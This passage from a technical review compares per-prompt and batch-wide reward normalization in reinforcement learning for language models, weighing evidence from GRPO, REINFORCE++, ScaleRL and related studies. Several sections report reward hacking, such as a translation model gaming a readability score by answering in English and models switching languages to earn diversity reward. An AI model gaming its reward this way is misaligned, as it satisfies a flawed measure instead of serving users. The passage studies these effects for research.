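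This experiment does not include plain REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues explain that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training on such hard problems, where many prompts yield only wrong answers. If 5% of the answers in a batch are correct, plain REINFORCE++ gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.23, even when all 16 answers to its prompt are wrong. For prompts with only wrong answers, these small advantages just add noise, and subtracting the group mean sets them to zero. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues therefore return to making answers to the same prompt compete, which they hypothesize causes overfitting, and compute only the divisor over the whole batch.

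They recommend plain REINFORCE++ when it is hard to obtain several answers from the same starting point, and advise using rewards of −1 and 1 with it instead of 0 and 1. Batch-wide normalization alone doesn't explain the choice of rewards, because it produces the same advantages from both schemes. The KL penalty may explain it. REINFORCE++ includes the penalty in the reward, so doubling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers halves the penalty's relative weight. Halving the penalty coefficient β would have the same effect.

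## Controlled comparisons on reasoning tasks with right-or-wrong rewards

Hu and colleagues mostly compared complete methods, so their results rarely show which part of a method caused the difference in results. Other teams changed only the normalization when training language models on mathematics, keeping the data, loss and learning rate the same. Hu and colleagues cite two of these studies, along with a third about shortening answers, under the heading "Third-Party Validation". Most of the tests subtract the group mean in every version and vary only the divisor, so the batch-wide version in those tests is REINFORCE++ with group baseline, not the original REINFORCE++.

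### Batch mean or group mean

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the original formula, which takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Each training step used 128 problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The easy, medium and hard training sets had 5,000 problems each, so a full run of 500 steps went through each problem about 13 times.

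The uncertainty in their results is hard to judge because their configuration lists a single random seed and they present the results as smoothed curves without a table of final scores. The shaded bands around the curves show how much accuracy fluctuated within a run, so they don't measure variation between runs.

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's normalization gave steadier training and higher final accuracy than the batch formula or no normalization. Training with the batch formula often collapsed when nearly all the rewards in a batch were the same. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a few outliers dominating the update, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. If 95% of the answers in a batch are correct, the batch formula gives each wrong answer an advantage of −4.4, and at 99% it gives −9.9. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO's advantages never fall below −2.65.

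With rewards of 1 and −1, the batch formula worked well again. This is puzzling because the formula produces the same advantages from both reward schemes unless the reward includes a KL penalty, and these runs had none. The difference must come from chance or from an implementation step not in the formula. If chance can determine whether a run collapses or succeeds, the comparison between the batch formula and GRPO is unreliable too.

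The same unexplained pattern may lie behind Hu and colleagues' advice to use rewards of 1 and −1 with plain REINFORCE++.

### Easy data shrinks the batch standard deviation

Liu and colleagues next stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. On easy problems, the model soon got most answers right and the standard deviation fell quickly. Removing the division made training on these problems more stable and the model more accurate. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed fairly high, and both versions performed about equally well.

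The text and figure caption for this test describe batch-level normalization without the standard deviation, which would subtract the batch mean, but the printed equation subtracts the mean reward of the answers to a single prompt. If the text is right, the versions with and without the division differ only in step size, and dividing by the standard deviation acts like a learning rate that rises as the model improves. The division multiplies the centered rewards by 2 when half the answers are correct, by 4.6 at 95% and by 10 at 99%. If the equation is right, the version without the division also had a different baseline, which may explain its stability.

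The shrinking standard deviation is a problem for Hu and colleagues' claim that, with a batch of 1,024 answers or more, the batch mean and standard deviation "converge to stable constants". A large batch measures the current standard deviation precisely, but the true value still changes as the model learns.

Dividing by the batch standard deviation keeps the average squared advantage over the batch at 1. This is a problem when little is left to learn from the data, because the advantages stay just as large. In a batch of 1,024 answers that are 99% correct, about ten wrong answers account for 99% of the total squared advantage.

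### The same mean with two divisors

The most relevant test in the study subtracts the group mean in both versions and divides by either the group or the batch standard deviation. Liu and colleagues ran it on the base models of both sizes, with easy and with hard data, and report that the batch standard deviation worked clearly better. This is the strongest published result for batch-wide scaling with right-or-wrong rewards, but it too has only one listed seed and no table of scores.

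Their explanation is that the batch standard deviation makes the gradients smaller and so prevents excessive updates. But dividing by the standard deviation of the centered rewards, as Hu and colleagues do, generally makes the advantages larger than GRPO's. Silent groups, whose rewards are all equal, contribute only zeros to the centered rewards, which lowers the batch standard deviation. The squared advantages then average 1 over the whole batch, whereas under GRPO they average 1 only over the mixed groups. If a quarter of the groups are mixed, the typical advantage is twice as large under batch-wide scaling as under GRPO.

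Liu and colleagues may instead have divided by the standard deviation of the original rewards, as their formula for batch normalization does. In that case, their explanation can hold when about half the answers are correct, because batch normalization multiplies centered rewards by 2, while GRPO with eight answers per prompt multiplies them by between 2 and 3.02. On easy data with 95% correct answers, however, batch normalization multiplies them by 4.6, which exceeds GRPO's maximum. Smaller gradients therefore cannot explain an advantage on both kinds of data.

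The result also fits poorly with their advice to drop the standard deviation on easy data. On such data, the batch standard deviation shrinks whether one subtracts the group mean or the batch mean. If this shrinking caused the instability, combining the group mean with the batch standard deviation should also have been unstable, yet that combination did better than GRPO. The batch mean may have been the cause instead, which would fit the earlier test if that test followed the printed equation.

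From these results, Liu and colleagues built a method called Lite PPO. It combines the group mean and the batch standard deviation with a loss that averages over all tokens instead of first averaging within each answer. On the base models, Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and its variant DAPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor, because Lite PPO also differs from GRPO in how it averages the loss, which by itself helped the base models in a separate test. It also differs from DAPO in clipping and in how it handles overlong answers and silent groups.

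Jian Hu, the first author of *REINFORCE++*, also co-authored this study, so it is not independent validation. *REINFORCE++* cites the study's finding that normalizing by the batch standard deviation worked better than normalizing by the group standard deviation. It does not mention that its own original formula did worse than GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1.

### Magistral: no significant difference

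*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a similar test of three versions, all of which subtracted the group mean. The first did no further normalization, the second divided by the group standard deviation, and the third divided by the standard deviation over the minibatch, which in these experiments was the whole batch. The Mistral team saw no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how fast the answers grew longer, and chose the minibatch version for all their experiments. They do not describe repeated runs, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

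The length result supports the suspicion that Dr. GRPO's shorter answers came from dropping the division by each answer's length. Mistral's loss also removes that source of length bias, by dividing by the total length of all answers in a group, and the standard deviation then made no visible difference to length.

Mistral's choice of training problems also reduced the divisor's effect. For mathematics, the team sampled 16 answers to each problem and removed the problems that the model never solved or solved most easily. They then repeated the filtering with a stronger model. The two rounds left 38,000 of the 501,000 correctly formatted problems. This filtering removes many of the very easy and very hard prompts to which per-prompt scaling gives more weight.

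On the other hand, per-prompt scaling could do more harm with these rewards than with pure right-or-wrong rewards. An answer earned 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for being correct, with small adjustments for length and language. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and one also breaks the format, the rewards are 0.1 seven times and 0 once, with a standard deviation of 0.033. GRPO then gives the badly formatted answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. Such groups may have been too rare to matter once the model had learned the format.

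Per-prompt scaling can also help when rewards have several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GRPO followed the format in 76% of answers. Without division by the standard deviation, it did so in 0%, compared with 5% before training, while accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. This may be because per-prompt scaling amplifies the groups in which only the format differs, and without it the correctness reward dominates the updates. A batch-wide divisor would not amplify those groups relative to the others either, but *GDPO* does not test one in this comparison.

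### ScaleRL: similar curves over thousands of GPU-hours

The largest comparison is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which shares no authors with *REINFORCE++*. The team, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Their main model had 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 48 mathematics problems with 16 answers each, rewards of 1 and −1, and no KL penalty.

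They measured progress on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, sampling 16 answers to each problem per evaluation. The standard error from sampling the answers is therefore at most 0.4 percentage points. This is far more precise than a test on 30 competition questions, but it is weaker evidence of generalization because the problems are like those in training.

Khatri and colleagues compared per-prompt scaling, batch-wide scaling and no scaling in a first round of runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, always subtracting the group mean. All three methods performed similarly. The researchers chose batch-wide scaling because they considered it theoretically sound and found it "marginally better".

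For the second round, they started from the complete recipe and undid one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. To compare the runs, they fitted a curve to the success rate $R$ as a function of the computing time $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^b}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the model has made half its total gain, and a larger exponent $b$ makes the curve steeper. The curve therefore has separate parameters for how good a model can become and how quickly it gets there.

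Three independent runs of the full recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues set the error margin at 0.02. Going back to per-prompt scaling left the ceiling within this margin, as did each of the other changes. Any gain in the final success rate from batch-wide scaling was therefore too small to detect in this setting.

Batch-wide normalization might still make training faster. When Khatri and colleagues refitted all the curves with a common ceiling, the full recipe had the steepest slope. But they acknowledge that the exponent's error margin is hard to estimate, and their other runs suggest that it is considerable. In one series, they varied the number of answers per problem while keeping 768 answers in each batch. They describe the resulting curves as essentially unchanged, yet the fitted exponents ranged from 1.92 to 2.44.

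That series is also relevant to Hu and colleagues' argument that a batch should cover more prompts with fewer answers each. The ceiling was 0.585 with eight answers to each of 96 problems, 0.610 with the original setting of 16 answers, and 0.595 with 32 answers to each of 24 problems. These results show no sign that covering more prompts helps, although the series stops well short of one answer per prompt.

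The second round was not very sensitive to individual choices. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first round, but undoing this in the complete recipe made little difference. The recipe also drops silent groups and stops using a problem once the model has solved it at least 90% of the time. Dropping these easy problems removes some of the cases where the two divisors would differ most. The result therefore applies to batch-wide scaling within a well-tuned recipe, and other setups could be more sensitive to the choice of divisor.

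Hu and colleagues describe the finding more strongly, writing in quotation marks that batch-level normalization was "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance". These words do not appear in the October 2025 text of the ScaleRL paper. Its closest statement about normalization is that the batch-wide version was marginally better, and the 16,000-hour runs give no evidence of a difference in final performance.

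Omitting the divisor altogether lowered the score by almost 14 points in the tool-use experiment in *SeeUPO*, but *Magistral* and ScaleRL found no such penalty. Removing the divisor changes the size of every update, so the effect can depend on the learning rate, the optimizer and the scale of the rewards. The batch and group divisors scored nearly the same in the *SeeUPO* experiment, with a slightly larger gap in the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts (72.9% with the batch divisor and 70.1% with the group divisor).

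### When training cuts off long answers

Hu and colleagues' remaining example is *DLER* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer tokens. It penalized length simply by truncating any answer that exceeded a limit. According to Hu and colleagues, accuracy declined under per-prompt normalization in this setting but stayed stable under batch-wide normalization.

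However, *DLER* reports that accuracy on AIME-24 fell with plain batch-wide normalization and truncation. The full recipe, which adds a higher clipping limit and filters out prompts without a balanced training signal, recovered the loss. The published curve compares batch-wide normalization with the full recipe over 450 steps, so it does not isolate the effect of the divisor.

Truncation could plausibly make per-prompt scaling more harmful because it adds noise to the rewards. A correct line of reasoning that runs past the length limit never reaches its final answer, so it earns no more than a wrong one. Suppose the model can solve a problem every time, but one of its eight answers runs too long. Without truncation, all eight answers would earn the same reward and the group would produce no update. With truncation, GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of −2.65, and the resulting update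 only trains the model to write less.

Switching from batch-wide to per-prompt scaling raises the weight of this update by a factor of about 1.5 relative to an evenly split group, as it does for any group split seven to one. The update therefore pushes the model harder toward short answers on problems it already solves. This could contribute to a loss of accuracy when truncation is common, but the factor is modest, and truncation favors short answers under either divisor.

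Khatri and colleagues did not compare the divisors at high truncation rates. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning with a phrase that prompts the model to give its final answer, and in the 8-billion-parameter runs fewer than 5% of answers were truncated during most of training. They found that truncation rates of 10% to 15% typically made training unstable. Their early baseline, which used per-prompt scaling, broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and they attribute this to truncation.

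### Why the differences are small

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point to the lower limit on a mixed group's standard deviation, which is 0.24 for right-or-wrong rewards and up to 16 answers per prompt. GRPO's divisors therefore stay within a factor of about two of each other, which limits how far per-prompt scaling can turn the update. Let $a$ and $b$ be the smallest and largest standard deviations among the mixed groups of a batch. Per-prompt scaling multiplies each group's part of the batch-scaled update by a number proportional to $1/\sigma$. If the updates for different prompts are orthogonal, so that none of them helps or hurts another, Kantorovich's inequality gives a lower bound for the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

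$$\cos(\text{angle}) \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{ab}}{a+b}.$$

The table shows the resulting limits. The last row uses the exact weights for finite groups to compare a prompt the model solves 5% of the time with one it solves 50% of the time.

| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard deviation of a mixed group | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Largest ratio between two groups' divisors | 1.15 | 1.51 | 2.07 | 4.03 |
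| Largest angle between the two updates | 4° | 12° | 20° | 37° |
| Extra weight on a 5% prompt from per-prompt scaling | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.19 |

Liu and colleagues used eight answers per prompt, so the two divisors should have produced updates at most 12 degrees apart on the same batch. ScaleRL used 16, which raises the limit to 20 degrees. Typical angles are smaller, because a batch reaches these limits only with a particular mixture of the most lopsided and most evenly split groups. The angle can exceed these limits if the updates for different prompts strongly oppose each other, because they may cancel with one divisor but not with the other.

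Sampling noise can turn an update much further than this. Wei and colleagues measured it in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run. They approximate the expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts in the batch and $\nu$ measures the noise. The constant $c$ is the cosine for an infinitely large batch, which is 1 for the mean-only advantage. In the running task with 200 actions per attempt, $\nu$ was about 4,000. With 1,024 attempts per batch, the expected cosine is then 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. In the easiest pendulum task, $\nu$ was only 13 and the angle would be 6 degrees. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, while the divisor keeps favoring the same kinds of prompts, so a small systematic turn can still matter in a long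 run. But one needs precise measurements and several runs per method to see it.

Wei and colleagues also compared per-prompt scaling directly with the mean-only advantage in these control tasks. They trained small networks for 5,000 updates with five random seeds and batches of 4 to 65,536 attempts, usually 16 from each starting position. Every update had the same length regardless of gradient size, which removes the differences in step size that complicate the language-model experiments. With update length fixed, dividing the whole batch by one number has no effect, so the mean-only results also apply to REINFORCE++ with group baseline.

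On a score from 0 to 1, the two versions differed by no more than 0.003 at every batch size, except in the pendulum task with 25 actions. The rewards were continuous, so the standard deviation had no lower limit. In the running task and the longest pendulum task, the group standard deviations mostly stayed within a factor of about three of each other. This range is somewhat wider than the maximum factor of 2.07 for right-or-wrong rewards with 16 answers, yet the two versions still scored almost the same. The comparison used small networks in simple simulations. It does not test the divisor on language models, because Wei and colleagues used only per-prompt scaling in their language-model runs.

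In the pendulum task with 25 actions, the standard deviation at the 95th percentile was 22 times that at the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times later. Per-prompt scaling gave as much weight to starting positions where the attempts hardly differed as to those with the most to learn from, and its scores fell behind. With five actions, the ratio reached 300,000, but the distorted weights did no harm because even a batch of four attempts was enough to learn the task.

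## Chat training and other graded or noisy rewards

When rewards are simply right or wrong, the standard deviations that per-prompt scaling divides by can differ only so much between groups that contain both right and wrong answers. That limit doesn't hold for chat, where a reward model outputs a continuous score and a group's standard deviation can be tiny without being zero. If per-prompt scaling does serious damage anywhere, it should be with such graded scores.

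### Near-ties under each divisor

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two groups of three answers. One group has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the second group are a tenth as large, but so is the standard deviation (0.041 against 0.408), so per-prompt scaling gives both groups the same advantages. If the two groups make up a batch, their centered scores have a shared standard deviation of 0.29, and dividing by it preserves the tenfold difference.

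| Scores | Per-prompt scaling | Batch-wide scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −1.72, 0, +1.72 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.17, 0, +0.17 |

The group with nearly tied rewards accounts for half of the total squared advantage under per-prompt scaling and 1% under batch-wide scaling. Giving it half makes sense if the small reward gaps reflect real differences in quality, but not if they are mostly scoring error.

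Scoring error can be large. Weng and colleagues use language models to grade each answer against a checklist written for its prompt and to give it an overall mark. They scored the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times, and an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding automatic checks of explicit requirements, such as a word limit, reduced this to 11.8%. No choice of divisor would prevent these flips, since dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, but the divisor affects how much an advantage with the wrong sign changes the model.

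A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors are consistent. For example, it may always overrate long answers. Such a bias pushes the language model in the same direction across prompts, whereas random errors largely cancel over many updates. When the answers to a prompt are about equally good, the bias may account for most of the difference in their scores, and per-prompt scaling enlarges that difference. Per-prompt scaling could plausibly encourage reward hacking this way.

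Reward models also make the batch mean a worse baseline. Their training usually uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave that difference unchanged, so the training does not determine how scores for different prompts compare. Suppose the near-tied group had scores of 2.45, 2.5 and 2.55. Plain REINFORCE++ would then give all three answers advantages between +0.9 and +1.0, while the best answer in the other group would get −0.48. Subtracting each group's mean removes these offsets.

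### When dividing amplifies noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the problem with a simple model. An answer's score is its true quality $f_i$ plus noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2.$$

Per-prompt scaling divides by $\sigma_r$, so the advantages in every group have a variance of 1, even when little of that variance comes from true differences in quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

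Dividing by $\sigma_r$ scales signal and noise equally within a group, so the harm comes from how it changes the groups' relative weights. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 everywhere, while true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 in one group and 0.02 in another. Noise then makes up 1.5% of the variance in the first group and 86% in the second. The second group contributes 1.8% of the total squared advantage under batch-wide scaling, but half under per-prompt scaling.

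In the same model, per-prompt scaling can also reduce noise. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in one and 0.5 in the other, the noisier group contributes 95% of the squared advantage under batch-wide scaling and half under per-prompt scaling. Per-prompt scaling therefore helps when the noisiest groups have the widest reward spreads and hurts when they have the narrowest. Reward models could produce either pattern, so experiments are needed to find out which they produce.

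### Chat training without the divisor

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight answers per prompt and a reward model that scored quality. They compared per-prompt scaling with the mean-only advantage under three rewards. The first was the quality score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others in its group, either in its four-word sequences or in its meaning as judged by a classifier.

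GPT-4o, which was not used in the training reward, judged the answers on two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard figures cover creative writing. The last column shows how many answers with different meanings the model gives when it responds to the same prompt repeatedly.

| Reward | Scaling | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | Distinct answers |
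|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | per-prompt | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | none | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × distinct word sequences | per-prompt | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × distinct word sequences | none | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × distinct meanings | per-prompt | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × distinct meanings | none | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Removing the divisor improved eight of the nine results. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model per version, and the error ranges on Arena-Hard overlap slightly even in the quality-only runs, where the gap was seven points. But the three pairs of runs serve as a rough replication, and removing the divisor raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.5 to 5.3 points in each pair. This is stronger evidence than Hu and colleagues' single Llama-3-8B comparison, which found the opposite.

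The experiment doesn't include a batch-wide divisor. REINFORCE++ with group baseline gives prompts the same relative weights as the mean-only advantage, so a gain that comes from those weights should also appear with REINFORCE++, but a gain that comes from step size might not.

Step size alone does not obviously explain the result, because quality and diversity improved together. The model gave 5.28 distinct answers before training and 2.08 after GRPO with the quality reward. If the mean-only version had just trained less, it would probably have had more diversity but lower quality. A shorter step would have improved both only if GRPO had already passed the point where more reward meant better answers.

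On competition mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that scaling neither helped nor hurt. They attribute this to the rewards having no noise. Such rewards also limit the range of the divisors, which is another reason to expect this result.

Weng and colleagues found a similar benefit from leaving out the divisor, with better control of the step size. They subtracted the group mean and multiplied by 6. This gives the same advantages as GRPO when a group's standard deviation is one sixth. Groups with wider spreads get larger advantages than under GRPO, and near-ties get smaller ones. In the two-group example, the extremes become ±3 and ±0.3.

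Weng and colleagues compared scaling by a fixed factor with per-prompt scaling while training a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on instructions, writing and decision problems. Both versions improved at about the same rate at first. Later, the version with the fixed factor learned faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions with checkable requirements. Weng and colleagues describe the experiment as diagnostic and present the results only as smoothed curves. The training reward covers the kind of requirements IFEval tests, so the result suggests better learning but is not evidence of less reward hacking.

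A fixed factor can also behave differently from a batch-wide divisor over a long run. Weng and colleagues expect answers to the same prompt to become more alike in overall quality as training goes on. The batch standard deviation would then shrink, and dividing by it would enlarge every advantage, as happens on easy mathematics problems, while the fixed factor would stay at 6.

### Batch-wide scaling in a recommendation task

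*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares batch-wide scaling with per-prompt scaling. The models answer Reddit requests for films, books or music with a list of 20 titles, and a title earns reward if people recommended it in the original thread. Each model writes eight lists per request. At each position in the list, training subtracts the mean reward of the eight lists, then divides by the standard deviation over either those eight lists or all 384 lists in the batch. The test score is recall, the percentage of people's recommended titles that appear in the model's list.

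The usual method for this task picks one of the people who replied and gives a title a reward of 1 if that person named it. This reward is very noisy; for film requests, the choice of person accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Li, Jiang and colleagues also tried a pooled reward, which is 1 if anyone who replied named the title.

The choice of divisor made little difference with either reward. In the eight settings where both versions started from the same model, per-prompt scaling led by an average of 0.07 points with the one-person reward and 0.01 points with the pooled reward. The largest gap with the pooled reward was 0.69 points in favor of per-prompt scaling, for the 2-billion-parameter film model. These rewards are all 0 or 1, so a group's spread cannot become tiny. Noise alone evidently does not make per-prompt scaling harmful.

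Another option is to average the votes, so that a title's reward is the fraction of people who named it. This removes the noise from choosing one person but allows rewards to differ by tiny amounts. Suppose 40 people replied, and one of the eight lists contains a title that a single person named. The rewards at that position are 0.025 once and 0 seven times. Per-prompt scaling gives the list an advantage of +2.47, the same as if all 40 people had named the title. (The figure is slightly below the usual 2.65 because the study uses the sample standard deviation.) With a batch-wide divisor, the title with one vote would get a fortieth of the advantage of a title that everyone named.

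One Llama-3.2-3B run with averaged votes and per-prompt scaling collapsed after about 850 steps. Its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, and its answers grew from 150 to more than 400 tokens. With batch-wide scaling, the same model kept improving beyond that point, though its KL divergence briefly reached 10.6 and its lists later grew too long. Neither run used the study's controls on list length.

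With those controls, per-prompt scaling of averaged votes worked well on a different model, Qwen3.5-2B. It reached a recall of 22.53, compared with 21.95 for batch-wide scaling, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.98 points for the difference. Over three random seeds it matched the pooled reward, but KL divergence briefly spiked to 392 in one run. The collapse was therefore a worst case, although combining per-prompt scaling with averaged votes remained fragile.

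Another experiment varied how many people's votes were averaged, which changes both the noise and the smallest possible spread. It used the 2-billion-parameter model and sampled requests in proportion to their number of replies. The scores are recall on validation data, averaged over two seeds for the fixed divisor and three for per-prompt scaling.

| People averaged for each reward | 1 | 2 | 4 | All |
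|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed divisor for all prompts | 23.52 | 24.00 | 24.67 | 24.86 |
| Per-prompt scaling | 24.00 | 24.26 | 24.65 | 23.68 |

With a fixed divisor, recall improved each time more votes entered the average. With batch-wide scaling, it rose by a similar total, 1.4 points. Per-prompt scaling gave higher recall at first, equal recall with four people, and lower recall when the average included everyone. With four votes, per-prompt scaling can enlarge a single vote by at most a factor of four, while for a request with 40 replies the limit is a factor of 40.

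This is the clearest evidence for the noise-amplification argument, because the two divisors diverge where small spreads become possible. It also helps explain the better result with averaged votes on the same model. That run sampled all requests equally, so requests with many replies, where the amplification is strongest, came up less often.

### What would count as evidence of reward hacking

The recommendation results are evidence about learning, not reward hacking, because the test measures the same thing as the reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues had other language models judge the lists, but only to compare rewards, not divisors. Showing reward hacking would require an outside judge of quality and a comparison at equal KL divergence, as it would for Hu and colleagues' KL curves.

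The GPT-4o results in Li, Zhang and colleagues' chat experiment show that per-prompt scaling led to worse answers by an outside standard. They don't show whether the same would hold at equal distance from the starting model. Removing the per-prompt divisor also doesn't prevent reward hacking. The team's standard method already leaves out per-prompt scaling, yet when they rewarded distinct word sequences on mathematics problems, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

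*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, with translation models that earn one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to hack the readability reward, maximizing the Japanese readability score by answering in simple English with no Japanese characters.

The study compares GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a new method, MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own group standard deviation before adding the rewards together. GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments were not part of the reward, compared the translations with those of the model before training. A score of 50% means no improvement.

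| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Dr. GRPO beat GRPO in four of the five cases, which supports the claim that per-prompt scaling encourages hacking. But GRPO also pushed the readability score further in those four cases. In the fifth, Dr. GRPO pushed it further and got the lower rating from the judge. So the results also fit a simpler explanation, that whichever method moves further toward the flawed reward does more damage. Dr. GRPO may have moved less in the other four because leaving out the divisor made its steps shorter. Only a comparison at equal KL divergence could separate the two explanations.

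MO-GRPO's larger gains come from more per-prompt scaling, not less. When GRPO adds two uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the rewards' correlations with the sum are 0.98 and 0.20, so the training signal depends little on the second reward. Dividing the sum by a group or batch standard deviation does not change these correlations. Scaling each reward separately makes both 0.71. In this task, the main cause of hacking was the imbalance between the rewards, which a batch-wide divisor would not have corrected.

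*GDPO* combines per-prompt and batch-wide scaling. It scales each reward within its prompt's group, adds the results and then normalizes the sum over the batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as the number of rewards increases. Without the batch step, training occasionally failed to converge. This supports using batch-wide scaling to control step size, but it is not evidence against per-prompt scaling, which *GDPO* uses both with and without the batch step.

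Adding rewards before scaling can also make the spread of the total small even when the answers differ considerably on each reward. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that negatively correlated rewards partly cancel in the sum. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their correlation is −0.95, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.095. Per-prompt scaling then enlarges the small differences that remain in the sum.

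Reward hacking also occurs in image generation. In *GARDO*, removing the per-prompt divisor improved quality measures that were not part of the reward. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, and rewards rose while the pictures became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another. They also blame the divisor, describing an "illusory advantage" in which dividing by a small standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences in score.

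Their solution keeps the per-prompt divisor and changes the reward. A second model compares the eight images for a prompt in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the comparisons give a strict ranking, the rewards are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The best image then gets an advantage of +1.53 even if all eight are almost equally good. The new reward still enlarges small differences in quality, so its success must come from something else, such as more reliable judgments from the comparison model.

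Their results also show how an outside measure can fail to detect hacking. The first column below is the score on a benchmark that measures how well images match detailed prompts, and the other three are scores from quality models not used in training.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
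| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Share of pairwise wins | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 scores produced oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well, yet all three quality scores not used in training rose. Training on UnifiedReward produced dark images but improved every reported metric. Automatic scores may miss the same flaws as the training reward, so human ratings would be a safer test.

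The next table lists which divisors each study compared and how it measured quality.

| Study | Divisors compared | Measure of quality outside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, chat | per-prompt, none | GPT-4o judge, diversity |
| Weng and colleagues, open-ended tasks | per-prompt, fixed factor | none independent of the rewarded requirements |
| Ichihara and colleagues, translation | per-prompt, none, per-prompt for each reward | GPT-4o-mini judge |
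| *GARDO*, images | per-prompt, none | other quality and diversity measures |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, images | per-prompt throughout | other quality models |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues, recommendations | per-prompt, batch-wide | none for the divisors |
| Hu and colleagues, chat | per-prompt, batch-wide | Arena-Hard judge |

Only Hu and colleagues' own chat experiment tests a batch-wide divisor with a reward model and an outside judge, and the per-prompt divisor scored slightly higher in it. None of the studies compares the divisors at equal KL divergence. The argument that batch-wide scaling reduces reward hacking in chat is therefore based mostly on experiments that removed the divisor altogether.

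## Training models to state probabilities

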